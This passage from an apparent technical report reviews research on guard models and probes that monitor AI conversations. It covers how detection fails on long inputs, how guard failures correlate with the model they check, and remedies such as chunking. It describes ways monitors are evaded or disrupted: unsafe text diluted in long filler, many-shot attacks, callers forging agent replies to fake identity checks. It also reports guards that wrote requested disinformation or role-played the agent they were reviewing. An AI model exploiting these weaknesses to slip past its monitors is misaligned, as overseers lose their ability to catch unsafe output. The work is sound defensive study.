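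The assessment comes after the response, so an operator who wants to stop an agent from deleting a shared folder still needs a check that runs before the command does.

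## Whether a guard model's detection holds over long inputs

Having a guard model review a whole conversation helps only if it can still detect unsafe content in a very long text. Published recall figures come mostly from short texts, so they don't show whether it can. In *LongGuard*, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences measured how recall changes as harmless text builds up around an unsafe passage. They also looked inside the guards for the cause of these changes and tried remedies that need no further training.

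### An unsafe passage in a growing text

The researchers took short safe and unsafe prompts and replies from 17 existing safety benchmarks and embedded each in text from English Wikipedia. To keep this filler harmless, they had a set of guards check every piece and discarded any that even one flagged. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words. The benchmark passage came at the start, the end or one of three points in between. Each guard then judged the whole text, and its verdict counted as correct if it matched the passage's original label.

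The longest texts are about 44,000 tokens, shorter than the 300-message conversation of 60,000 tokens in the earlier examples. An inserted passage also only approximates drift, because the surrounding text didn't lead to it.

The test covered 15 guard configurations, counting Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes separately. From the shortest texts to the longest, average recall fell by 50 points, while the share of safe items the guards let through fell by only 1.3 points. The table gives the recall of six guards at five of the eight lengths.

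| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.0% | 7.3% |
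| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

WildGuard is slightly better than gpt-oss-safeguard on the shortest texts, but on the longest it misses nearly all the unsafe items, while gpt-oss-safeguard still flags more than two thirds of them. An operator who compared the two only on short texts would not have seen this difference.

Averaged over all 15 configurations, 29 points of the 50-point loss occur by 4,096 words, or about 5,500 tokens. Llama Guard 4 loses more than half of its recall by 1,024 words. The longest texts may have exceeded some guards' context windows, but that can't explain the losses at these shorter lengths.

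It is unclear why gpt-oss-safeguard holds up so well. It was the largest guard tested, and it reasons in writing before giving a label. But two other guards that write out their reasoning, GuardReasoner and a small Nemotron model, lost 44 and 63 points, and PolyGuard had the second-highest recall on the longest texts with only 7 billion parameters.

Some guards also failed to give readable verdicts on the longest texts, where 39.7 percent of WildGuard's outputs and 36 percent of those from one Nemotron guard didn't follow the required format. The researchers counted every such output as wrong, so it appears as a miss on an unsafe item and a false alarm on a safe one. In practice, if the operator's code treats an unreadable verdict as a failed check, it will hold back those unsafe replies, along with many harmless ones. For gpt-oss-safeguard, 6.5 percent of outputs were unreadable, which could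 account for up to 6.5 of the 15 points it lost.

Guards also found unsafe passages more often at the start or end of a text than in the middle, and for user prompts this gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. For replies, guards did best when the passage came first, and a passage at the end had little advantage over one in the middle. A long reply that begins well and turns harmful towards the end is therefore hard to catch.

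### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler to an unsafe passage makes the text longer and the unsafe share smaller. Dilution is the loss of detection caused by the smaller share. To separate dilution from the effect of length, the researchers made a second set of texts with no filler by repeating the unsafe passage until the text reached the target length. A 100-word passage would appear more than 300 times in the longest of these.

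| Content of the text | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage with neutral filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

With the unsafe share held at 100 percent, the guards lost about a third as much. The researchers conclude that dilution is the main cause and attribute the remaining loss to effects of length, such as the limits of a guard's context window. The test probably doesn't fully separate the two causes. Repetition gives a guard hundreds of chances to detect the same passage, so the 18-point loss may understate the effect of length alone.

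Recall also closely tracked the share of the text that was unsafe. When the unsafe passage made up at least half of the text, guards flagged 73.7 percent of unsafe prompts and 83.5 percent of unsafe replies. When it made up less than 0.5 percent, they flagged 31.7 percent of the prompts and 33.6 percent of the replies. A single unsafe reply of average length in the 300-message conversation would be 150 of 45,000 words, or 0.33 percent, which would put it in the lowest group.

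Recall was slightly higher, by 2 to 4 points, when the Wikipedia filler was on a similar subject to the unsafe passage than when it was random. The researchers suggest that related text keeps the guard's attention on the risk, while unrelated text draws it away. In the LongSafety experiments, by contrast, related documents made primary models less safe than unrelated ones did.

Wikipedia articles are an unusual setting for a harmful request, so the researchers repeated the test on six of the guards with three other kinds of filler. With real multi-turn chats, average recall fell from 68.7 percent at 256 words to 27.3 percent at 32,768. It fell from 83.7 to 49.0 percent with program code, and from 71.7 to 38.7 percent with Chinese Wikipedia text. The chat result matters most here because ordinary conversation would surround an unsafe reply in a chatbot's transcript.

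### From attention to the verdict

The same six guards served for a study of the mechanism. Each of them produces its verdict from the last token of its input. By that point the network has read the whole text, and it computes a score for every possible next token, including "safe" and "unsafe". The researchers followed the effect of dilution through three steps:

1. The last token divides its attention among all the tokens before it. From the shortest to the longest texts, the share that went to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5, and the filler's share grew.
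2. With less attention on the passage, the score for "unsafe" lost ground to the score for "safe". The difference between the two scores, called the margin, shrank in all six guards.
3. A guard outputs "unsafe" only when the margin is above zero. If the margin shrinks from 4 to 1, the verdict stays the same, but if it shrinks to −0.5, the guard lets the text through.

In the texts made of repeated passages, attention to the unsafe content rose with length, and the margin showed no general decline. This would be expected if dilution, rather than length, causes attention and the margin to fall.

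Attention, margin and recall were also correlated across the 48 combinations of six guards and eight lengths. After the researchers controlled for length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin and 0.83 between margin and recall. Correlations can't show that one causes the next, so the researchers also intervened directly, using texts of 8,192 words or more.

The guards flagged 47.8 percent of the unsafe items when all the text was visible, and 70.2 percent of the same items when everything except the unsafe passage and the prompt template was hidden. This is close to a direct test of the fresh-reader argument, and the result supports it.

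As a control, the researchers left an equal amount of filler visible instead of the passage, and the guards flagged 24.0 percent of these cases. So shortening the input doesn't help by itself. But the visible filler should have been harmless, so some of the flags behind the 70.2 percent may also have been accidental.

Another intervention targeted attention heads, the units within each layer that each distribute attention in their own way. In each guard, the 5 percent of heads that focused most on the unsafe passage supplied between 28 and 52 percent of the total attention it received. Largely the same heads focused most on the passage in the general-purpose models the guards were built from, so safety training seems to have strengthened existing heads more than it created new ones.

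Multiplying these heads' attention to the unsafe passage by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. These heads therefore contribute to detection, but the gain is much smaller than the 22 points from hiding the filler, so their weak attention can be only part of the problem.

### Splitting the text into chunks

If dilution is the problem, an operator can use chunked detection to make the unsafe passage a larger share of the text the guard reads at once. The program splits the input into short segments, runs the guard on each one separately, and flags the whole text if the guard flags any segment. A 100-word unsafe passage makes up 0.3 percent of a 32,768-word text but 78 percent of a 128-word segment that contains all of it.

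*LongGuard* tested splitting texts into chunks of 64 to 512 words. On average, 128-word chunks worked best for texts of 512 to 16,384 words, and 256-word chunks worked best for the longest texts. For 256-word texts, leaving the text whole worked slightly better than any chunk size.

These chunks don't overlap, so a boundary can cut an unsafe passage in two. The guard in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) avoids this by using overlapping windows, and it too flags the input if any one window is unsafe. ServiceNow's *AprielGuard* (2025) applies a similar method to Llama Prompt Guard 2, which has a very short context window. It splits the text into overlapping chunks and uses the highest chunk score for the whole text.

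Most of the extra computation from splitting the input comes from repeating the guard's instructions in every call. With a 500-token policy, reading the 60,000-token conversation in one call takes 60,500 tokens. Splitting it into 128-word chunks takes 352 calls and about 236,000 tokens, three quarters of them repetitions of the policy. Caching can avoid much of this repeated processing. Each additional chunk is also another chance for a false alarm.

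For context drift, a more important objection is that a 128-word chunk is shorter than the average message in that conversation. A guard that reads such chunks is in effect reviewing each message alone, so it misses harm that depends on earlier turns.

In *RST-Guarder*, Zhang and Wan (2026) try to keep some of the connections between segments. Their method first runs a parser based on rhetorical structure theory, which describes how parts of a text relate, such as when one explains or contrasts with another. An existing guard scores each segment, and a probabilistic model then combines the scores according to that structure. If a reply quotes a threat and condemns it in the next sentence, a guard that reads only the quotation may flag it. A method that takes account of both sentences may avoid this error.

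Zhang and Wan report that their method improves detection on long inputs with several widely used guards and significantly reduces false positives, which simple chunking tends to increase. The method targets long single responses. A conversation that drifts over 200 turns is more loosely structured than an essay, so a parser may find fewer useful relations in it.

### Sharpening attention and choosing settings by length

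The other remedy in *LongGuard* leaves the text whole and changes how the guard reads it. A head turns its raw scores for the earlier tokens into attention weights with an exponential function, and the researchers add a temperature τ to it:

weight of a token ∝ exp(score / τ)

In an unmodified guard, τ is 1. A lower value enlarges the differences between scores. If a head gives an unsafe token a score of 2 and a filler token a score of 1, the unsafe token gets 2.7 times the filler token's weight at τ = 1 and 7.4 times at τ = 0.5. The method needs no labels at the time of use because it relies on heads that already give more weight to unsafe content. The researchers sharpen between 1 and 10 percent of the heads.

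The best chunk size or temperature depends on the guard, the length of the text, and whether the guard is judging a prompt or a reply, so a table lists the best setting for each case. The guard first reads the text normally. If it flags the text, that verdict stands. If not, the program looks up the setting for that length and runs the guard again with it.

The next table gives average results for six guards. "Many-shot attacks" are prompts that put a long series of harmful example dialogues before the real request. The last two rows use existing test replies that the researchers padded with Wikipedia text.

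| Test | Measure | Unmodified | With chunking | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot attacks | Recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| Harmful instructions hidden in harmless text | Recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 |
| Padded replies, Qwen3Guard test set | F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 |
| Padded replies, ReasoningShield test set | F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 |

Chunking raises scores by 22 points on average, and sharpening raises them by 13. Chunking helps most on long texts. On the main test, the unmodified guards' F1 score falls from 82.7 at 256 words to 40.2 at 32,768 words. With chunking, it falls only from 85.0 to 79.4.

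Nearly all of this gain comes from chunking itself, not the choice of settings. A single fixed setting for each guard raised the average over the five tests from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full lookup table raised it to 83.6. An operator who doesn't want to maintain the table therefore loses 1.4 points on average.

The gains from chunking also varied widely between guards. Two Nemotron guards gained about 40 points, Qwen3Guard gained less than 2, and PolyGuard gained nothing. On the many-shot attacks, chunking raised YuFeng-XGuard's recall from 10.6 to 100 percent. The example dialogues in the prompt had disrupted this guard's output so badly that 88 percent of its verdicts were unreadable, and chunking helped by breaking up the series of examples, not by reducing dilution. Chunking can therefore also protect a guard from text that would change how it behaves.

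Counting the first normal reading, chunking processed 1.4 times as many tokens as a single call on the shortest texts and 2.9 times as many on the longest. Sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many. Chunking works with any guard, but sharpening requires access to the guard's internal attention, so an operator can use it only with open models.

### Probes that read activations

Dilution also affects probes, which read a model's activations instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most were trained only on short prompts. The researchers then tested the probes on prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by adding code repositories before or after a short request.

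The simplest probe gives every token a score and takes the average. Suppose the 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 2, clearly on the harmful side. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still spreads the weights over the whole prompt. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments computes a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so harmless text elsewhere can't lower the result. The table compares these probes with two Gemini models that classified the prompts by following written instructions.

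| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Ten-token window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

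The first two probes nearly stop working on long prompts. Training on long prompts fixes this, and so does the window probe. Training on long prompts gives slightly better detection but costs 22 times as much, mainly because the activations don't fit in the chips' memory. The window probe gets most of the same benefit while training only on short prompts. Taking a maximum can produce many false positives, though. One related design caught all the long attacks but also flagged 44 percent of the long harmless prompts.

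Gemini 2.5 Flash did no worse on the long attacks than on the short ones, so a capable model can find a clear harmful request in a very long text. The smaller Flash Lite missed more than half. But even frontier models miss more when they review very long agent transcripts than when they review short ones.

The window probe solved the problem of length, but it still missed 26 percent of multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become openly malicious over several turns. Its training data had included such attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14 percent. Kramár and colleagues monitored only the model's inputs, so their results don't show whether a probe would detect the model's own replies getting worse.

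### When the evidence is spread out

All the remedies that have worked so far look for harm in one place. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) applied the same kind of remedy to two tasks, and it helped with only one.

kNNGuard is a guard that needs no training. It stores a language model's activations for 50 allowed and 50 forbidden example texts, and judges a new text by which examples its activations most resemble. It normally uses only the activations at the last token. Ronchetti tested this part of the guard with two models of about 4 billion parameters. On harmful content, its average AUROC was 0.74 for texts of up to 256 tokens and 0.55, little better than guessing, for texts of more than 1,000.

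One cause was that the guard compared long texts with short examples. Activations shift as a text gets longer, so the long texts didn't closely resemble any of the examples. Using long examples for long texts raised the AUROC to 0.72. Ronchetti then had the guard read the activations at every 256th token and average the results from the two most suspicious positions, which raised it to 0.83. Here the mismatch in length hurt detection more than dilution did, perhaps because the harmful content wasn't confined to one passage. A separate part of kNNGuard, which uses another model and reads only the first 256 tokens, still reached 0.79 on the long texts.

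The second task was to check whether an answer agreed with the document before it. Long examples raised the AUROC on long documents only from 0.56 to 0.61, and reading every 256th token lowered it back to 0.56. The answer came at the end, so the model had not yet read it at the earlier positions.

A guard has a similar problem when it must connect a reply with something said 100 turns earlier, because no single stretch of the conversation contains both. The most suspicious stretch may contain a user's threats, but it won't show that the model encouraged the user.

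### The price of a wide review window

A wide review window leads to dilution. A guard that reads only one short output avoids this, which is an advantage beyond price and privacy. The dilution seen with wide windows also supports Albrethsen and colleagues' suspicion about why the guards in their test gained nothing from reading whole conversations.

Reviewing each output alone loses its advantage when the output itself is long. An agent's report or a model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words, and in the tests with padded replies, the unmodified guards had F1 scores of only about 52 to 54. An operator may therefore still need to split up the longest outputs.

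Self-assessment has the widest window of all, although Claude is far larger than the guards in these tests and may lose much less.

The choice of guard matters most for operators who need a wide window. When the window grows from 256 to 32,768 words, gpt-oss-safeguard's recall falls by 15 points and WildGuard's falls to zero. Training on long sequences may narrow the difference. ServiceNow trained *AprielGuard* on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, and Google DeepMind's attention probe worked on long prompts because it was trained on long data.

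Short notes about earlier turns look better because they cause little dilution. But a model has to write them, and if it does so late in the conversation, it has to find one sentence about a court order among thousands of others.

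## Whether a guard model fails on the same cases as the model it checks

Many guard models perform worse on long inputs, and long contexts can also change how the primary model behaves. If both happen in the same conversations, the guard will be worst at detecting problems in the conversations where the operator most needs it.

Suppose a primary model gives an unsafe reply in 1 percent of conversations, and its guard misses 10 percent of unsafe replies on average. If the guard also misses 10 percent of this particular model's unsafe replies, multiplying the two rates gives the share of conversations in which an unsafe reply gets past both models, 0.1 percent. If the guard misses more of them, the two models have correlated failures, and unsafe replies get through more often.

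### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s. To make critical software more reliable, they proposed having separate teams write versions of the same program and deciding the output by vote. In their calculations, they assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

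Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million test cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and the others were right on more than 99 percent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 127 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

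Contact between the students probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because each one the researchers first analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line.

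Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave a mathematical reason to expect separately written programs to fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so other programs are more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers never communicate. They proved that, on average, separately written programs fail independently only if every input that occurs in use is equally likely to cause a failure.

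### Length as a common cause

Their model assumes that all the programs come from the same development process. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends it to programs developed by different methods, which is closer to a primary model and a guard.

Let *m*(*x*) be the chance that the primary model gives an unsafe reply in case *x*, and *g*(*x*) the chance that the guard would miss an unsafe reply in that case. If their averages over all cases are *p* and *q*, then:

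chance that both fail = *pq* + Cov(*m*, *g*)

The covariance, Cov(*m*, *g*), is the average of (*m*(*x*) − *p*) × (*g*(*x*) − *q*). It is positive when the guard tends to be worse in the cases where the primary model is worse, and zero when either model is equally reliable in every case. It can be negative if the guard tends to be better where the primary model is worse, and the pair then does better than independence would predict. However, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

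The next table applies the formula to invented figures, with conversation length as the common cause.

| Conversations | Share of all | Model drifts | Guard would miss drift | Drift goes undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Long | 10% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| All | 100% | 1.09% | 9.5% | 0.50% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1.09% × 9.5%, or 0.10%. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.005% + 0.1 × 5%, or 0.50%, nearly five times as much. The difference of 0.40 percentage points is the covariance.

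This guard catches 54 percent of drift. It would catch 90.5 percent if drift were spread evenly over all conversations, but 92 percent of drift happens in long ones, where the guard catches a smaller share. Within each length group, multiplying the two models' failure rates gives the right answer, so an operator who measured both models separately on short and long conversations could calculate the true figure.

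The example also shows that a guard's average miss rate matters less than where the guard improves. Eliminating its misses in short conversations would lower the average from 9.5 to 5 percent but leave undetected drift at 0.50 percent. The average would fall by the same amount if the guard's miss rate in long conversations dropped from 50 to 5 percent, but undetected drift would then fall to 0.05 percent.

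### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models learn from much of the same text, and some guards also belong to the same model family as the model they check, as when Llama Guard checks a Llama chat model. *LongGuard* found that six guards had largely inherited from their base models the attention heads that focus on unsafe passages. Rankings of these heads in each guard and its base model had a correlation of at least 0.74 in every pair.

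Models from different companies make similar mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard answered multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On HuggingFace, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

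On HuggingFace, this agreement was about 7 points higher when the two models came from the same company and about 8 points higher when they had the same base architecture. Most of the agreement therefore remains when the models differ in both company and architecture. More accurate models also had more errors in common. On Helm, agreement was over 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2 points higher when they came from the same company.

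Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others, treating the grader's own answers as correct. A grader then accepts a wrong answer whenever it gave the same answer. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the grader's own company or with its architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure the similarity of two models in a way that allows for their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both choose the right answer to at least 81 percent of questions by chance, so a high rate of agreement may mean little. Their measure, CAPA, corrects for this:

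CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA of 0 means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. If chance would give 80 percent agreement and the models agree 90 percent of the time, CAPA is 0.5. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not just their final choices.

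Nine judge models then graded other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B had answered 51 percent correctly and Qwen2.5-7B only 41 percent.

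Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes. This supports Kim and colleagues' result about accuracy, although both groups used data from the same HuggingFace leaderboard. Goel and colleagues also paired models of similar capability, so the trend may not apply to a small guard that checks a frontier model. They acknowledge that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not show that similarity causes the judges' bias.

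Models that choose the same wrong answers to exam questions may not miss the same dangers. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) directly measured how safety reviewers' misses overlap, using 560 agent actions that a reviewer should have blocked, such as deleting a production database. The reviewers were four language models (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) and a set of 174 text-matching rules.

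Two of the language models each missed 10.5 percent of the dangerous actions. If they had failed independently, both would have missed the same action 1.1 percent of the time, but the actual figure was 5.2 percent. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent reviewers. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, the formula is:

equivalent reviewers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(single miss rate)

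If the two models failed independently, the result would be 2. The actual result is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second model added about a third of what an independent reviewer would have added. Misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of language models, including the three that combined GPT-5.5 with a Claude model.

Yang could not determine how much of the correlation comes from similarities between the models and how much from some actions being hard for any reviewer to judge. Difficulty explained between 32 and 62 percent of it, depending on the method. Either cause leaves the operator with the same undetected actions, but choosing a less similar guard model would reduce only the part of the correlation that comes from similarity.

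### The same difficulty with long text

Long text can weaken both models at once, because each has to divide its attention over everything it reads. Choosing a guard from another model family doesn't remove this problem. Every guard in the *LongGuard* tests detected less in long texts, though the drop was much smaller for some than for others.

Whether length makes the two models fail together also depends on the primary model. Padding made Grok 4 Fast refuse harmful tasks less often and GPT-4.1-nano more often. If the guard reads the same long text and misses more because of its length, the covariance due to length would be positive for Grok 4 Fast and negative for GPT-4.1-nano, at least for refusals.

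The content of the text may partly offset the effect of its length. Related text made primary models less safe in the LongSafety experiments but slightly helped the guards in *LongGuard*. These results come from separate experiments with different models, so they indicate the likely direction of the covariance but not its size. To measure the size, a researcher would have to run a primary model and its guard on the same long conversations and count how often both fail.

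### A guard that joins the conversation

Chat models learn to write the next turn of a conversation. If an operator's program gives a guard model the conversation as live turns, the guard may continue the conversation instead of judging it.

*Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes a guard model at Parloa, a company that makes AI agents for customer calls. The guard reads the whole conversation at every turn. When it received the conversation as live messages, it began "role-playing" as the agent it was supposed to review. Parloa's developers solved this by putting the instructions and a written transcript into a single message. False triggers of a content filter fell by 71 percent and the guard's response time by 46 percent, with the same underlying model. Luque Pérez doesn't say how often the guard had played the agent or how many attacks it missed as a result.

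A guard that takes on the agent's role is exposed to whatever changed the agent's behaviour. If a caller has spent 40 turns persuading the agent to skip an identity check, a guard that continues as the agent may be persuaded too. Text can also disrupt a guard without persuading it, as the many-shot attacks did to YuFeng-XGuard.

Parloa also had to protect the guard from forged conversation history. In the company's security tests, callers wrote fake agent replies into their own messages to make it seem they had already passed an identity check. Parloa now labels everything the caller says in the transcript as untrusted and everything the system produces as trusted, and it disables any caller text that imitates a label. The labelled transcript improved detection of role-switching attacks by 11.6 points compared with a plain JSON transcript.

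The final guard caught 91.2 percent of the attacks in a test set of 1,803 labelled conversations and let through 95.3 percent of legitimate callers. The company reported these figures for its own product.

Parloa designed this guard to detect manipulation by callers, and it labels the agent's replies as trusted. That would be a weakness in a guard that looks for context drift. If the agent drifts and wrongly states that a caller has passed the identity check, its mistake becomes part of the trusted history. An operator worried about drift could instead treat the agent's statements as claims to check and trust only records that ordinary software creates, such as a log entry showing that the identity check ran.

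### Matching the remedy to the cause

An operator can make the guard's failures less like the primary model's in several ways, but most of them address only some of the causes of the overlap.

| Remedy | Similar training | Difficulty with long text | Guard swayed by the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard from another model family | Helps somewhat | Helps only if that guard handles long text better | Uncertain |
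| Shorter review window | No effect | Helps | Helps if the persuasive text is outside the window |
| Transcript presented as quoted text | No effect | No effect | Helps |
| Fixed rules in ordinary code | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| People reviewing random samples | Helps | Helps if they have time to read | Helps somewhat |

Among the remedies for long text, shortening the guard's window has the strongest evidence, which comes from the *LongGuard* experiments with hidden filler. However, a guard with a shorter window misses harms that depend on earlier turns. Quoting the transcript adds almost no overhead, and an operator can combine it with any of the other remedies.

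Fixed rules can address all three causes because they don't come from a language model. Yang's rules missed 13.4 percent of the dangerous actions, while the language model they were paired with missed 10.5 percent. But only 1.3 percent of the dangerous actions got past both, close to the 1.4 percent expected if their misses were independent, so the pair was equivalent to about two independent reviewers.

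Some of this success came from developers tuning the rules on one of the three sets of actions and adding rules after seeing failures on another. On the third set, the rules missed 53 percent of the dangerous actions. Yang also didn't test the rules against an attacker who adapts to them, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

Rules also cover only what a programmer can specify in advance. They can stop an agent from deleting a shared folder as reliably at turn 200 as at turn 2, but matching text patterns cannot show whether "Yes, go tonight" is dangerous advice. Rules are therefore more useful for checking agents' actions than chatbots' replies.

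Human reviewers can find cases that both models missed, but only if the operator selects some conversations without regard to the guard's flags. With the figures in the length example, 1,000 conversations chosen at random would contain about five with undetected drift, and 1,000 long ones would contain about 50, so sampling mainly long conversations uses reviewers' time much better. Reviewers may miss cases too. Claude Code's users approved almost every request, and the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared misconceptions without discussing the task.

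The operator can also measure the correlation directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using generative models to write, defend and test software, recommends doing this with a set of known flaws, some from the model under review and others from elsewhere, along with matching examples that have no flaw. It recommends a separate estimate for each type of flaw, because a reviewer may fail independently of the model on one type and together with it on another. It also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes. For context drift, the operator could divide the test cases by conversation length.

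Such measurements work best where failures are common. In the length example, undetected drift affects one in 20 long conversations but one in 20,000 short ones, so studying it in short conversations would require a very large sample. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when software must almost never fail.

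### The value of a correlated guard

Correlated failures reduce the value of a guard but rarely eliminate it. In the length example, the guard misses half of the drift in long conversations, but it cuts the share of conversations with undetected drift from 1.09 to 0.50 percent. In Yang's test, adding a second language model with correlated failures roughly halved the number of missed actions.

Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three programs from the 1986 experiment, deciding by majority vote, were on average about ten times more reliable than single programs, even though their failures were far from independent. Some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, however, because two faulty programs can outvote a correct one. A guard that can only block replies can't cause this problem, because it never lets through a reply that the system would otherwise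 have stopped, though it may raise false alarms.

The guard can still do harm indirectly if its operator overestimates how much it catches. An operator who multiplies the two average rates will expect 0.10 percent undetected drift when the true figure is 0.50 percent, and may then stop reviewing long conversations or give an agent more permissions.

Correlation also affects which check an operator should add next. For each possible group of three language models, Yang counted how many more dangerous actions a fourth check would stop. The fixed rules stopped 17 to 28 more, and a fourth language model stopped 0 to 13 more. These counts treat passing an action to a human as a miss. If it counts as a catch, the rules added only three catches for most groups and the fourth model added none.

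A check's own miss rate was a poor predictor of how many more dangerous actions it would stop when added to a group of three models. Under the stricter count, extra rules for cloud services reduced the rule set's misses by 20 percent but stopped none of the actions that the groups had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of the dangerous actions when used alone, but for each group it stopped two or three actions that the group had missed.

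## What the published detection figures do and do not show

To measure how much context drift a guard model misses, an operator would have to test it on long conversations in which the primary model's behaviour had really changed. Published figures come from other kinds of test, some of which differ so much that their figures are useless for this purpose.

### Short prompts and single messages

Artificial Analysis's comparison is a typical short-text benchmark. Each guard classified the same 7,232 prompts. Of these, 5,083 are real messages to a public chatbot demo, about 7 percent of them toxic, and 1,699 come from a set of synthetic and human-written prompts. The other 450 are handmade, and more than half of those are harmless but contain words common in unsafe requests. The three sets count equally in the headline score, so one handmade prompt counts roughly 11 times as much as one real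 message.

Artificial Analysis concludes that no single guard is best, because some guards catch more unsafe prompts but also block more harmless ones. It did not vary prompt length. It tested the guards only on prompts, leaving the reply slot in each guard's template empty, so its results don't measure how well a guard reviews a primary model's output at any length. It wants future benchmarks to cover multi-turn conversations and tool calls.

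In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 single-message prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3 percent, but its accuracy fell from 91.0 percent on prompts from public datasets to 33.8 percent on the 145 new prompts. Many of the new prompts hide the request in an ordinary business or research setting. In one, someone who claims to work for a vendor asks how to get into the vendor database. Young suspects that the guards had been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the new prompts may be harder or different in style.

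For some guards, the overall scores exaggerate this gap. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones, and a guard that rarely flags anything gets nearly all the harmless prompts right. Llama Guard 3 8B's overall score falls from 51.1 to 24.8 percent, but its recall on harmful prompts, calculated from Young's totals, is 21 to 22 percent for the public prompts and 19 to 27 percent for the new ones, so its recall may not have fallen at all. Qwen3Guard's recall did fall, from about 90 percent to between 29 and 36 percent.

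The choice of test material can matter as much as text length. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 22 percent of the harmful prompts in Young's test but 66 percent of the unsafe items in the shortest *LongGuard* texts.

Two of the guards Young tested also sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. A Nemotron guard did so in 13.6 percent of its responses and one of IBM's Granite guards in 11.1 percent. In some cases they wrote the disinformation article or manipulation script that the prompt asked for. Parloa's guard responded as the agent when it received a whole conversation as live messages, but these two guards answered the prompt after a single message.

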